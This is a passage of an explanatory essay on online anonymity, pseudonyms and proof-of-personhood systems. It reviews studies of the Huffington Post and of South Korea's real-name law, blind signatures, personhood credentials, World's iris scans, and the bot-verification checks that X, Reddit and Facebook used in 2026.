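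Which rule is better depends on the decision. An owner who would charge the bicycle outdoors once their credence in a defect reached 0.2 is better off without real names, because they would take this precaution 68% of the time when there is a defect, instead of 5%. They would also take it needlessly 20% of the time when there isn't one. A shop that would stop selling the bicycle only if its credence reached 0.8 needs a report under a real name. If the chance of a planted report rose to 80%, the ratio without real names would fall to 1.15, and the engineer's warning would persuade almost nobody.

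Anonymous abuse can also drive away the people Frost-Arnold wants to protect. She accepts that anonymity may have no net benefit unless a community enforces civility, and that it could do more harm than good if coordinated harassment became overwhelming. Her remedy includes moderators who remove abuse. They will struggle if a banned member can return under a new name a minute later, so enforcing civility requires identities that are at least somewhat lasting.

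Véliz, in *Online Masquerade*, proposes using pseudonyms so that people risk little for desirable speech and a lot for undesirable speech. An engineer who posts under a respected pseudonym has a reputation to lose, but an employer who doesn't know who the engineer is can't fire them. Frost-Arnold leaves aside penalties that fall only on an online persona, though she expects them to share many of the problems of real-name accountability. Such penalties probably do encourage conformity, because someone who has spent three years earning a good reputation may hesitate to risk it on an unpopular truth. Three years of posts may also contain enough detail for a determined employer to work out who wrote them.

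### Three rules at the Huffington Post

Until December 2013, people could comment on the Huffington Post, an American news site, under any name and easily switch to another. The site then required new users to verify their accounts through Facebook, but still let them appear under a pseudonym. In June 2014, it moved its comments to Facebook's system, which showed each person's Facebook name and picture and could show the comment to their friends.

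Moore, Fredheim and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberation and Identity Rules*, collected more than 45 million comments from before and after these changes. They used software to measure the comments' cognitive complexity, which earlier research had linked to how well speakers justify their opinions. Long words and words like "because" and "perhaps" raise the score, while negations and words like "absolutely" lower it.

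Complexity was highest under lasting pseudonyms. Among 47,657 people who commented both before and after the first change, the score rose by 0.24 points. The researchers could follow only 8,805 people into the Facebook period, all of whom had already been using their Facebook picture. Their scores rose by 0.21 at the first change and fell at the second.

These effects are small. The score combines ten word counts, each put on a common scale. If the counts varied independently, 0.24 points would be less than a tenth of the standard deviation, which measures how much individual comments differ. Moore and colleagues compare this difference with a gap of 0.32 between government and opposition speakers in the Swiss parliament.

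The researchers conclude that people changed how they wrote, and that the departure of trolls explains little of the improvement. But they also report that the average across all users rose by about 0.6 points, so changes in who was commenting could also have had a large effect. The number of commenters fell sharply after the first change. The researchers see this as a sign that the site had removed fake accounts, but some honest people may also have left because they didn't want to use Facebook.

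The researchers suggest that complexity later fell because people argue less when friends, relatives and colleagues may be watching. They cite a study in which people were 80% less likely to give reasons for their opinions on Facebook than on news sites. However, the move to Facebook changed the layout of the comments as well as the names, and there was no similar site still using the old rules to compare it with. The Huffington Post may also have changed how strictly it moderated.

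Moore describes an earlier analysis of the same site, which found that offensive language declined in each successive period, mostly when lasting pseudonyms replaced throwaway ones. Comments were most complex under pseudonyms but least offensive under real names, although insults aimed at "you" were more common under real names than under pseudonyms.

The pseudonyms in this study lasted partly because a Facebook check made new accounts harder to get. Readers shouldn't expect the same results on a forum where people can invent a new name every minute.

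### South Korea's real-name law

South Korea required identity checks on its largest websites from 2007. The Constitutional Court of Korea, in *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2* (2012), explains how the law worked. Before posting, users usually had to give details such as their name and national resident registration number for a credit-rating agency to check. Websites had to keep the information until six months after a post came down. The law covered 35 sites in 2007 and 153 in 2009, after the government extended it to all sites with at least 100,000 daily users.

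Despite its name, the law didn't require sites to display real names, and most let people use nicknames. Users could be traced, but other users usually couldn't tell who they were, so the law is a poor test of what happens when everyone can see who is speaking.

Cho and Kim (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, studied a large political forum where people used nicknames. They counted posts containing swear words or slanderous expressions in the 60 days before and after the law took effect, and in the same periods a year earlier.

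| Share of posts | Before the law | After the law | Same periods in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With swear words | 5.2% | 3.7% | 6.0%, then 6.7% |
| With slanderous expressions | 31.2% | 27.8% | 29.2%, then 33.5% |

The study gives the share of slanderous posts after the law as 22.7%, but the counts it reports work out to 27.8%, the figure in the table. By either figure, abuse fell in 2007 after rising in 2006. On a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, swearing stayed at about 4.7%, and about 18% of posts still contained slanderous expressions after the law.

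It's unclear why the law would have had this effect, because most large sites already checked people's identities when they signed up. Existing members had nothing new to do, but news coverage of the law may have reminded them that the police could trace them. Average daily posts on the nickname forum fell by 16% in the first three weeks, from 462 to 388, but the number of people posting didn't fall significantly. Over six months both numbers rose, apparently because of political events.

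Other studies are less favourable to the law. Poynter (2012) reports that South Korea's communications regulator found malicious comments had fallen by only 0.9%. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, examined 13,219 political comments posted on 26 news sites before the April 2012 election. By then, the government had announced the law's repeal and many sites had stopped checking identities. On sites that still checked, 18.1% of comments were abusive, compared with 11.5% on the others.

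This doesn't show that identity checks cause abuse, since only five of the sites still used them, and those five may have attracted angrier readers. Cho and Kwon also found abuse in 10.7% of comments from people who chose to log in with a social media account, compared with 17.0% of other comments. But people who choose to show their profiles may be more polite to begin with.

The law's risks became clearer in July 2011, when AP's *SKorea* (2011) reported that hackers had stolen the personal information of about 35 million users of the websites Nate and Cyworld, including names, phone numbers and identity numbers. The next month, the government said it would scrap the law, according to Index on Censorship's *South Korea* (2011). Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users to use their real names* argues that the law made the breach worse. The law probably wasn't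 the only cause, since large sites had been collecting identity numbers before it required them to. Stolen numbers also undermine identity checks, because someone can use them to pass as another person.

On August 23, 2012, the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law. The judges accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim, but held that police could trace offenders in other ways and that victims could have posts removed or sue. They said the regulator's own research didn't show a significant fall in defamatory posts. They also noted that the law drove users to foreign websites and kept foreigners and Koreans abroad from posting if they had no registration number.

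In its 2021 *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns*, the court struck down a similar rule for political posts on news sites. But in December 2022 it voted five to four to uphold identity checks on message boards run by public institutions, as reported in Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

### Polite lies and spare names

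None of these studies measured whether comments were true. A rival seller could write, "The battery may have failed because the maker used cheap cells," which is polite and gives a reason but may be a lie. An owner whose bicycle has just burned may post something true but much ruder.

A lasting pseudonym can help readers find the truth by letting them compare what someone said with what later turns out to be true. If the fire service publishes its findings in the autumn, forum members can see who was right in the spring and trust those people more next time. But this works only for claims that somebody eventually checks.

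Lasting pseudonyms also provide less accountability if one operator has several. Suppose that having a trusted voice in the forum is worth 10 to an operator, and that members have a 30% chance of catching a lie. An operator with only one respected name has an expected loss of 3 from lying, so a lie that gains 2 isn't worth telling. An operator with five respected names might lose only 1 by giving one up, because the other four are nearly as useful as all five. The expected loss falls to 0.3, so the same lie is worth telling.

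If one person runs five pseudonyms, each may have taken years to build, so each looks durable to other members. But if members stop trusting one, the operator can switch to another. The Huffington Post made it harder to run several names by requiring a Facebook account for each new one, and anonymous credentials might do the same without revealing who the person is. Without some such check, members can read all five records in full and still not know whether one person or five wrote them.

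## Proof of personhood and identity verification

A forum could limit each person to one pseudonym without learning anyone's name if an outside party gave each person a single identifier to use there. Friedman and Resnick called this a once-in-a-lifetime identifier and preferred it to making newcomers pay dues or an entry fee.

In Friedman and Resnick's scheme, an intermediary gives each person at most one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for each "arena", which may be a single forum or a group of them. The intermediary promises not to reveal who received which identifier. People may still join under an ordinary name, but other members then have a reason to distrust them, because they chose not to commit to one identity. In the game Friedman and Resnick analyze, members cheat anyone with an ordinary name and cooperate with anyone whose once-in-a-lifetime identifier has a clean record. Nobody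 then wants an ordinary name, honest newcomers don't have to put up with being cheated before they are trusted, and almost everyone cooperates. The identifier costs an honest person almost nothing, so unlike an entry fee, it doesn't keep poor people out.

### Signing a sealed envelope

An intermediary that knows who holds each identifier might leak the list or have to give it to a court. Friedman and Resnick avoid this with a blind signature, which lets someone sign a document without seeing it. They explain it with an envelope and carbon paper:

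1. Ana types a letter containing the identifier she wants and seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper.
2. She signs the outside with her real name and sends the envelope to the intermediary.
3. The intermediary checks that Ana hasn't asked for an identifier before. It then signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter.
4. Ana gets the envelope back unopened, takes out the letter and shows it to the forum.

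The forum sees the intermediary's signature but not Ana's name. The intermediary knows that Ana has an identifier but not which one.

Online, a random number replaces the envelope and hides the identifier from the intermediary. A small example uses RSA, a common signature method, and keeps only the remainder after dividing each result by 33. The intermediary signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, and anyone can check a signature by cubing it. Suppose Ana wants the identifier 5 and picks the random number 2. She multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, and sends the remainder, 7. The intermediary raises 7 to the 7th power and returns the remainder, 28. Ana divides this by her random number to get 14. That is a valid signature for 5, because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5.

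The intermediary saw only the 7, which could equally have come from the identifier 8 and the random number 14. Real systems use a number with hundreds of digits instead of 33, so that nobody can work out the intermediary's secret power from the public one.

The intermediary might still use timing to guess who owns an identifier. If Ana is the only person to request an identifier on Monday, and a new one appears on the forum that evening, it is probably hers. Friedman and Resnick suggest waiting for a random length of time before using an identifier. Someone whose battery burned this morning would then have to delay the warning, unless they had collected an identifier in advance.

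### How much one identifier should cover

Friedman and Resnick ask whether a single identifier should cover eBay's auctions of Beanie Babies (a collectible toy), all of eBay, or every auction site. When an identifier covers more auctions or sites, members have more history to judge each other by, and a cheat's bad reputation is known in more places. If each member has a single identifier across twenty support groups, someone who invents an illness may be able to disrupt only one group, because the other nineteen can exclude that identifier.

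A wide arena also exposes connections that people would rather hide. A teacher may not want colleagues in an education group to read what they wrote in a political one. At the extreme, each person would have one identifier for the whole internet, and a single slip would link their name to everything they had posted. The bicycle forum could sensibly share an arena with other cycling forums, where a dishonest seller might go next, but there is little reason to include a medical forum.

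### Proving that people are distinct by gathering them

Friedman and Resnick assumed that everyone already had a digital signature tied to their real identity. In 2008, Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed pseudonym parties, which don't require one. People gather at an announced place, and the organisers close the doors at a fixed time. Everyone then leaves one by one and receives one anonymous token on the way out. The organisers never ask for a name, a document or a scan. Other cities hold their parties at the same time, so nobody can collect two tokens. This meets Douceur's condition that all tests of identity take place at once.

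A token shows that its first holder was human and had no other token from that round, but it shows little about whether that person held one in an earlier round. The organisers don't know who received which token, so a banned forum member can pick up a new one at the next party. The organisers might also secretly give extra tokens to their friends, though anyone can count the people at the door and compare the total with the number of tokens in use.

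If a party takes two hours and an operator pays people $15 an hour to attend, a hundred tokens cost $3,000, compared with about $26 for a hundred phone verifications at the average American price. But each honest member also gives up two hours, and people who are ill, work that day or live far away get no token.

### Personhood credentials

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, define a goal that many kinds of issuer could meet. A personhood credential is a digital credential showing that its holder is a real person, without revealing which person. They set two requirements:

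- The issuer gives each person at most one credential, and has some regular process, such as an expiry date, to limit use by anyone but the original holder.
- Each holder has a separate pseudonym at each service, and nobody can link these pseudonyms through the credential, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

In a common design, Ana's phone stores a secret number. When she joins the bicycle forum, the phone combines the secret with the forum's name to compute her pseudonym. She always gets the same pseudonym on that forum, so the forum can detect if she signs up twice, but it is unrelated to her pseudonym on a political forum. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that Ana's secret belongs to one of the credentials the issuer has given out and reveals nothing else.

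Personhood credentials improve on the envelopes because the issuer learns only that Ana has enrolled. Friedman and Resnick's intermediary issues a separate identifier for each arena, so it knows which arenas she has joined or plans to join. If one of them is a support group for people with AIDS, that information alone could harm her.

Adler and colleagues rely on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or forge strong cryptography. The credential issuer doesn't have to meet every applicant. It can accept a passport as evidence, because the holder had to go through an in-person process to get it.

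### Iris scans

World, a project Sam Altman co-founded, checks that each user is a unique person by photographing their irises with a metal sphere called an Orb. The Block's *Reddit weighs using eyeball-scanning tech created by World crypto project* explains that the scan gives each person a unique mark and that new users receive a bonus in World's cryptocurrency.

To check that a newcomer hasn't already enrolled, an issuer has to compare them with everyone who has, which is much harder than recognising one person. A face scanner that wrongly matches one pair of people in a million is good enough to unlock a phone, because the phone compares each face only with its owner's. If the same scanner compared a newcomer with 10 million people, it would find about ten false matches. With that many people enrolled, even a scanner that wrongly matches one pair in 10 billion would wrongly turn away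 about 1 newcomer in 1,000. Irises vary more than faces, which makes them better suited to this task.

World's app handles three types of proof, but people still have to visit a device called an Orb for the one called Proof of Human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). The number of downloads is therefore a poor measure of how many people World has shown to be unique. ZURB's *Your face is the new password reset* says that World has struggled to attract people despite partnerships with Tinder, Zoom and Docusign. Its foundation nevertheless raised $52.5 million in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026).

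### Documents and selfies

Many companies ask for a photograph of a government document and a selfie, then use software to check that the faces match. This tells the company who someone is, which is more than a forum needs to know if it only wants to count people. Malwarebytes' *X wants your biometric data* reports that when X offered such a check, it said the check would help tie an account to a real person.

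A document check shows uniqueness only if the company compares each document or face with those it has already accepted, which requires keeping data from earlier checks. Airbnb says it deletes the facial identifier it uses to match a selfie with a document as soon as it has made the match. This protects the guest if someone later breaks into Airbnb's systems, but the company can't use that identifier to notice the same face on a second account. If the guest agrees, Airbnb keeps a separate template for up to a year to prevent misuse.

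Document checks are also getting easier to fool. Adler and colleagues note that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and that manipulators can buy photographs of real people holding their passports.

Some checks leave out the document and test only for liveness. *Explaining liveness detection* (Rijo, 2026) defines this test as deciding whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person who is present at the sensor. An attacker may hold a picture up to the camera, or bypass the camera and feed a generated video into the software. Even a perfect test would show only that some living person was there at that moment.

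| Method | Is a human involved? | Does each person have only one identity? | Can the operator escape a bad record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once-in-a-lifetime identifier | Yes, if the intermediary checks | Yes, within one arena | Not within that arena |
| Pseudonym party | Yes, on the day | Yes, until the next party | Yes, at the next party |
| Personhood credential | Yes, at enrolment | One for each issuer | Yes, by using another issuer |
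| World's iris scan | Yes, at the Orb | Yes, apart from matching errors | Only with someone else's credential |
| Government document | Usually | Only if the company looks for duplicates | Yes, if it doesn't |
| Liveness check | Yes, at that moment | No | Yes |

None of these methods shows that anyone is honest. A seller who falsely reports a battery fire in a rival's product can still scan their irises, show a passport or spend an afternoon getting verified.

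### Would one credential per person restore trust?

People who hope that credentials will restore trust in online communities could argue as follows:

1. Each person can get only one credential.
2. The person who got a credential controls the account that uses it.
3. Accounts that belong to different people provide independent evidence.
4. People who can't start again under a new name will avoid lying.
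5. Readers can therefore trust verified accounts, and can count how many agree.

Adler and colleagues reject a strict version of the first premise because they want several issuers, so that no single one controls who can take part. Each issuer would limit only its own credentials, so if the bicycle forum accepts five issuers, one person can hold five accounts. Twenty people who did this could cast 100 votes, as many as 100 members with one credential each. That is still far better than a forum where one person can cast 100 votes, and a small fixed limit may be enough for a community.

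The premise about independence is false as it stands. Forty employees of a rival seller are forty people, but they may all post what their manager tells them to. Credentials do make it less likely that one operator runs a whole group of accounts. In the earlier model of agreeing accounts, the owner started with a credence of 0.1 in the defect and a 5% chance that a single manipulator controlled every account. If credentials cut that chance to 0.5%, the owner's credence changes as follows:

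| Accounts, all reporting a defect | Credence with a 5% chance of one manipulator | Credence with a 0.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

Credentials barely help a reader judge a single report. They help a lot when there are three or ten reports, but twenty unanimous accounts remain suspicious even with credentials.

People who can't start again under a new identity have a stronger reason to tell the truth only if somebody is likely to catch them lying, and nobody on the forum can check the battery story. A seller who needs to lie only once, and has no other use for the forum, also loses nothing from a lifetime ban.

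So the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that credentials make it reasonable to count accounts, not to believe any particular one. Counting still matters a great deal in elections and polls, where each member is entitled to one vote whether or not they are honest. Adler and colleagues point to nearly 18 million comments that bots submitted in 2017, when an American regulator asked the public about its rules for internet providers.

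### Credentials for rent

The argument is weakest where it assumes that the person who got a credential still controls the account, because a credential may be worth more to a manipulator than to its owner. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people verify accounts with their own credentials and hand those accounts over to an AI system. Similar businesses already solve CAPTCHAs for bots for a fraction of a cent each.

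The limit per person should make credentials much more expensive than that. A worker can solve thousands of CAPTCHAs a day but has only one credential from each issuer to rent out. Friedman and Resnick also expected most people to be very reluctant to let others use their identities. Suppose renting a credential for the bicycle forum costs $20, and a planted story is worth $200 to a seller. Twenty rented accounts would cost $400, more than the story is worth, but three would cost only $60, and in the model three agreeing accounts are very persuasive.

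Rented credentials would do less damage to votes. Under Wagman and Conitzer's rule for costly voting, an option needed a lead of 5,000 to be certain of winning when votes cost two cents each. If each extra vote costs $20, which only cheats would have to pay, and the seller still stands to gain $200, a lead of five is enough.

Privacy makes renting pseudonyms cheaper. If someone who has never ridden a bicycle rents out their pseudonym on the bicycle forum, and the forum bans it, the ban can't affect their accounts on sites they care about. The owner has risked almost nothing, so the $20 estimate may be too high, especially where wages are low. A wider arena would put more of the owner's reputation at stake, but it would also let people link more of what the owner writes.

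Adler and colleagues' main remedy is to make holders prove regularly that they still have their credentials. If the forum required a new face or iris check every month, a seller would have to keep paying the owner, who might raise the price or stop cooperating. The checks also limit the use of stolen credentials. They work less well against coercion, because an employer who can order forty people to hand over their accounts can also order them to take the monthly check.

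### A verified person can post through a model

Even if nobody steals or rents Ana's credential, she may have a language model write her posts. The credential remains valid because she is human and the account is hers. It shows readers that a person is responsible for the account that described the fire, but not whether a person saw the fire.

Adler and colleagues accept this but reply that credentials limit the scale of deception. Someone can have an AI agent deceive people through a verified dating profile, but one profile will reach fewer victims than a thousand. A site could also forbid members to delegate their accounts and look for signs of it, such as posts at every hour of the day. The site would then have to detect AI activity, which credentials were supposed to make unnecessary, though a member who is caught can't simply open another account.

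Some credentials are meant to help AI agents participate online. An agent could prove that it acts for a real person without revealing who, and that person would lose the right to send agents if one of them misbehaved. Adler and colleagues imagine a marketplace where people's assistants negotiate sales this way. World is developing something similar. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reports that World's October 2026 tools for banks include verification of AI agents. A forum that accepts such agents will need a label to distinguish them from members who type their own posts.

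### The power of issuers

Unlinkable pseudonyms protect members' privacy from the issuer, but they don't stop a dishonest issuer from creating fake credentials. It could create 10,000 for people who don't exist, and the forum couldn't distinguish them from genuine ones, because the cryptography is designed to reveal nothing about the holder. Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits and publishing the software. An auditor could, for example, contact people chosen at random from the issuer's enrolment list. This would expose invented names, provided that the issuer can't use credentials that are missing from the list.

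Issuers can also decide whom to serve. A government could refuse credentials to dissidents, or ban the hardware that a foreign issuer needs. In India, companies have to apply to the government before they can identify people by Aadhaar, the national identity number. Having several issuers reduces these dangers but lets each person open more accounts. A forum with little at stake should probably accept many issuers, while one that holds binding votes may prefer a few.

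World has had disputes with regulators in several countries. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered the project, then called Worldcoin, to stop collecting data there. In January 2025, Brazil's regulator barred it from paying people for iris scans, reasoning that payment could influence the consent of people in need. Adler and colleagues note that governments have lifted some of the earlier restrictions.

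In December 2024, Bavaria's data protection authority ordered World to let people have their data deleted in line with European law. Adler and colleagues also suggest a "right to be forgotten" for people who lose trust in an issuer. But if an issuer erases every trace of someone's irises, that person can enrol again as if for the first time, so the issuer can't guarantee that nobody has two credentials.

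Websites can also abuse the system, for example by telling members to upload a passport to "renew" a credential that was supposed to keep them anonymous. *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) describes a software assistant that helps people decide what to show a website. In a study with 1,024 participants, each person saw a website, the credential it requested and sometimes a reason for the request, then chose whether to disclose the credential. The assistant showed them recommendations from experts, the opinions of other users, or both. The websites were imaginary, which made refusing easy, and people may give in more readily when a real site won't let them post.

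### People who have no credential

Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use online. Refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep one. Other people have documents but don't want to give a company a scan of their eyes.

One reply is that different issuers can accept different evidence. An iris scan requires no passport, and a pseudonym party requires neither a passport nor a scan, so some people whom document checks now exclude might gain access to services. The other is to keep credentials optional, so that they unlock extra features but everyone can still read and post without them.

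As more people pass an optional check, it tends to become harder to go without it. Suppose 5% of a forum's accounts belong to manipulators, and that 90% of genuine members verify themselves but only 10% of manipulators do. Manipulators then make up about 32% of unverified accounts. Readers now have good reason to be about six times as suspicious of a refugee who has no documents to verify with, even though the refugee has done nothing differently. Friedman and Resnick's scheme relies on similar pressure, because members cheat everyone who doesn't use a once-in-a-lifetime identifier, which is fair only if everyone can get one.

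User research has so far concentrated on people who would have little trouble using personhood credentials. The interview study *Personhood Credentials* (2025) recruited 23 people in the United States and Europe. Of these, 87% had a bachelor's degree, 65% had a background in technology, and all had used services that required them to verify their personhood. Such participants can identify confusing instructions and explain which issuers they would trust, but interviewing them can't show how a credential would work for someone with no passport and an old phone.

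### Losing the only identity one can have

If a person can have only one credential, losing it is serious. Suppose Ana loses the phone that holds her secret number. If the issuer gives her a new secret, she gets a new pseudonym on every site, and she loses her reputation because the forum can't connect the new pseudonym to her old one. A banned member could also return by pretending to have lost a phone. If the issuer refuses to replace the secret, Ana is shut out because of an accident.

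The issuer could keep enough information to cancel the old credential when it issues a new one. Adler and colleagues point out that the more recovery a system offers, the more it may have to store about each person. Alternatively, all credentials could expire on the same date each year, so that nobody who loses one has to wait more than a year for another. If new credentials also brought new pseudonyms, everyone would lose their reputation each year, and no ban could last more than a year.

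Moderators' mistakes also become more serious. If a forum of 10,000 members wrongly bans 1 in 1,000 each year, it shuts out ten innocent people annually. On an ordinary forum they could open new accounts, but a working credential system would prevent this. A forum that adopts one should therefore set end dates for most bans and have appeals heard by someone other than the moderator who imposed them.

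### What platforms do in late 2026

The largest platforms have mostly chosen weaker checks than these. In October 2026, X began sending liveness checks to accounts its systems suspect are bots. According to *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026), the user has to submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint readers. X also plans to let people wave a hand at the camera.

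Asking the holders of flagged accounts to look into a camera is a sensible way to follow up an unreliable bot detector. When only 5% of accounts are automated, about half of those flagged may belong to people, and a 30-second check harms them much less than a mistaken ban from X. But the check doesn't show that each account belongs to a different person. If X flags 50 of an operator's 1,000 accounts in a week, the operator could pass all 50 checks in 25 minutes, using the same face each time if X doesn't compare faces across accounts.

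Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced the site's checks in a post on March 25, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Permitted bots now carry an "[App]" label, and Reddit asks for proof that a human runs any other account that seems automated. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that most users won't see these requests, and that Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Reddit began with Face ID and passkeys, cryptographic keys that people usually unlock with a face, a fingerprint or a code. It was also considering World ID.

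Huffman aims to confirm that there is a person behind an account, "not who that person is" (quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*, 2026). He told an interviewer that he wants to know whether a human is using Reddit "regardless of the tooling" (quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics passkeys for proof of personhood*). Reddit doesn't forbid AI-written posts, according to a repost on longform.social, though the moderators of individual forums can.

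Checks that only confirm a human is present, such as unlocking a phone, would probably not have stopped the University of Zurich's secret experiment on r/changemyview, because one researcher could have passed them for all 34 of the team's accounts. A limit of one account per person would have been a much bigger obstacle, because the team would have needed 34 people willing to lend their credentials.

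In July 2026, Facebook introduced a badge for people who verify themselves with a selfie (Smith, 2026, *Meta launches new Facebook Verified badge for actual, real humans*). Two British campaigners, Babbs and Stewardson, are glad the badge is free but think users should be offered something better (2026, *Meta’s new “Facebook Verified” badge*). They want Ofcom, the British communications regulator, to set objective standards for how robust such checks must be. Without such standards, a "verified" badge may lead readers to assume that a platform has checked much more than it has.

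On October 29, Huffman announced that Reddit would become a "primarily logged-in experience". McKay (2026) reports in *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon* that the company will first test this in some markets outside the United States. Reddit says it wants to personalise what people see and stop programs from copying its content, which they mostly do without logging in. The change also suits Reddit's business, since people who log in or use the app bring in more than 80% of its revenue from users.

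The requirement applies to reading, so it won't provide any new information about who writes the posts. It could increase the number of fake accounts, because companies that now copy Reddit's pages without logging in would have a reason to open some. A bicycle owner looking for reports of battery fires may also have to create an account to read posts from unverified accounts.
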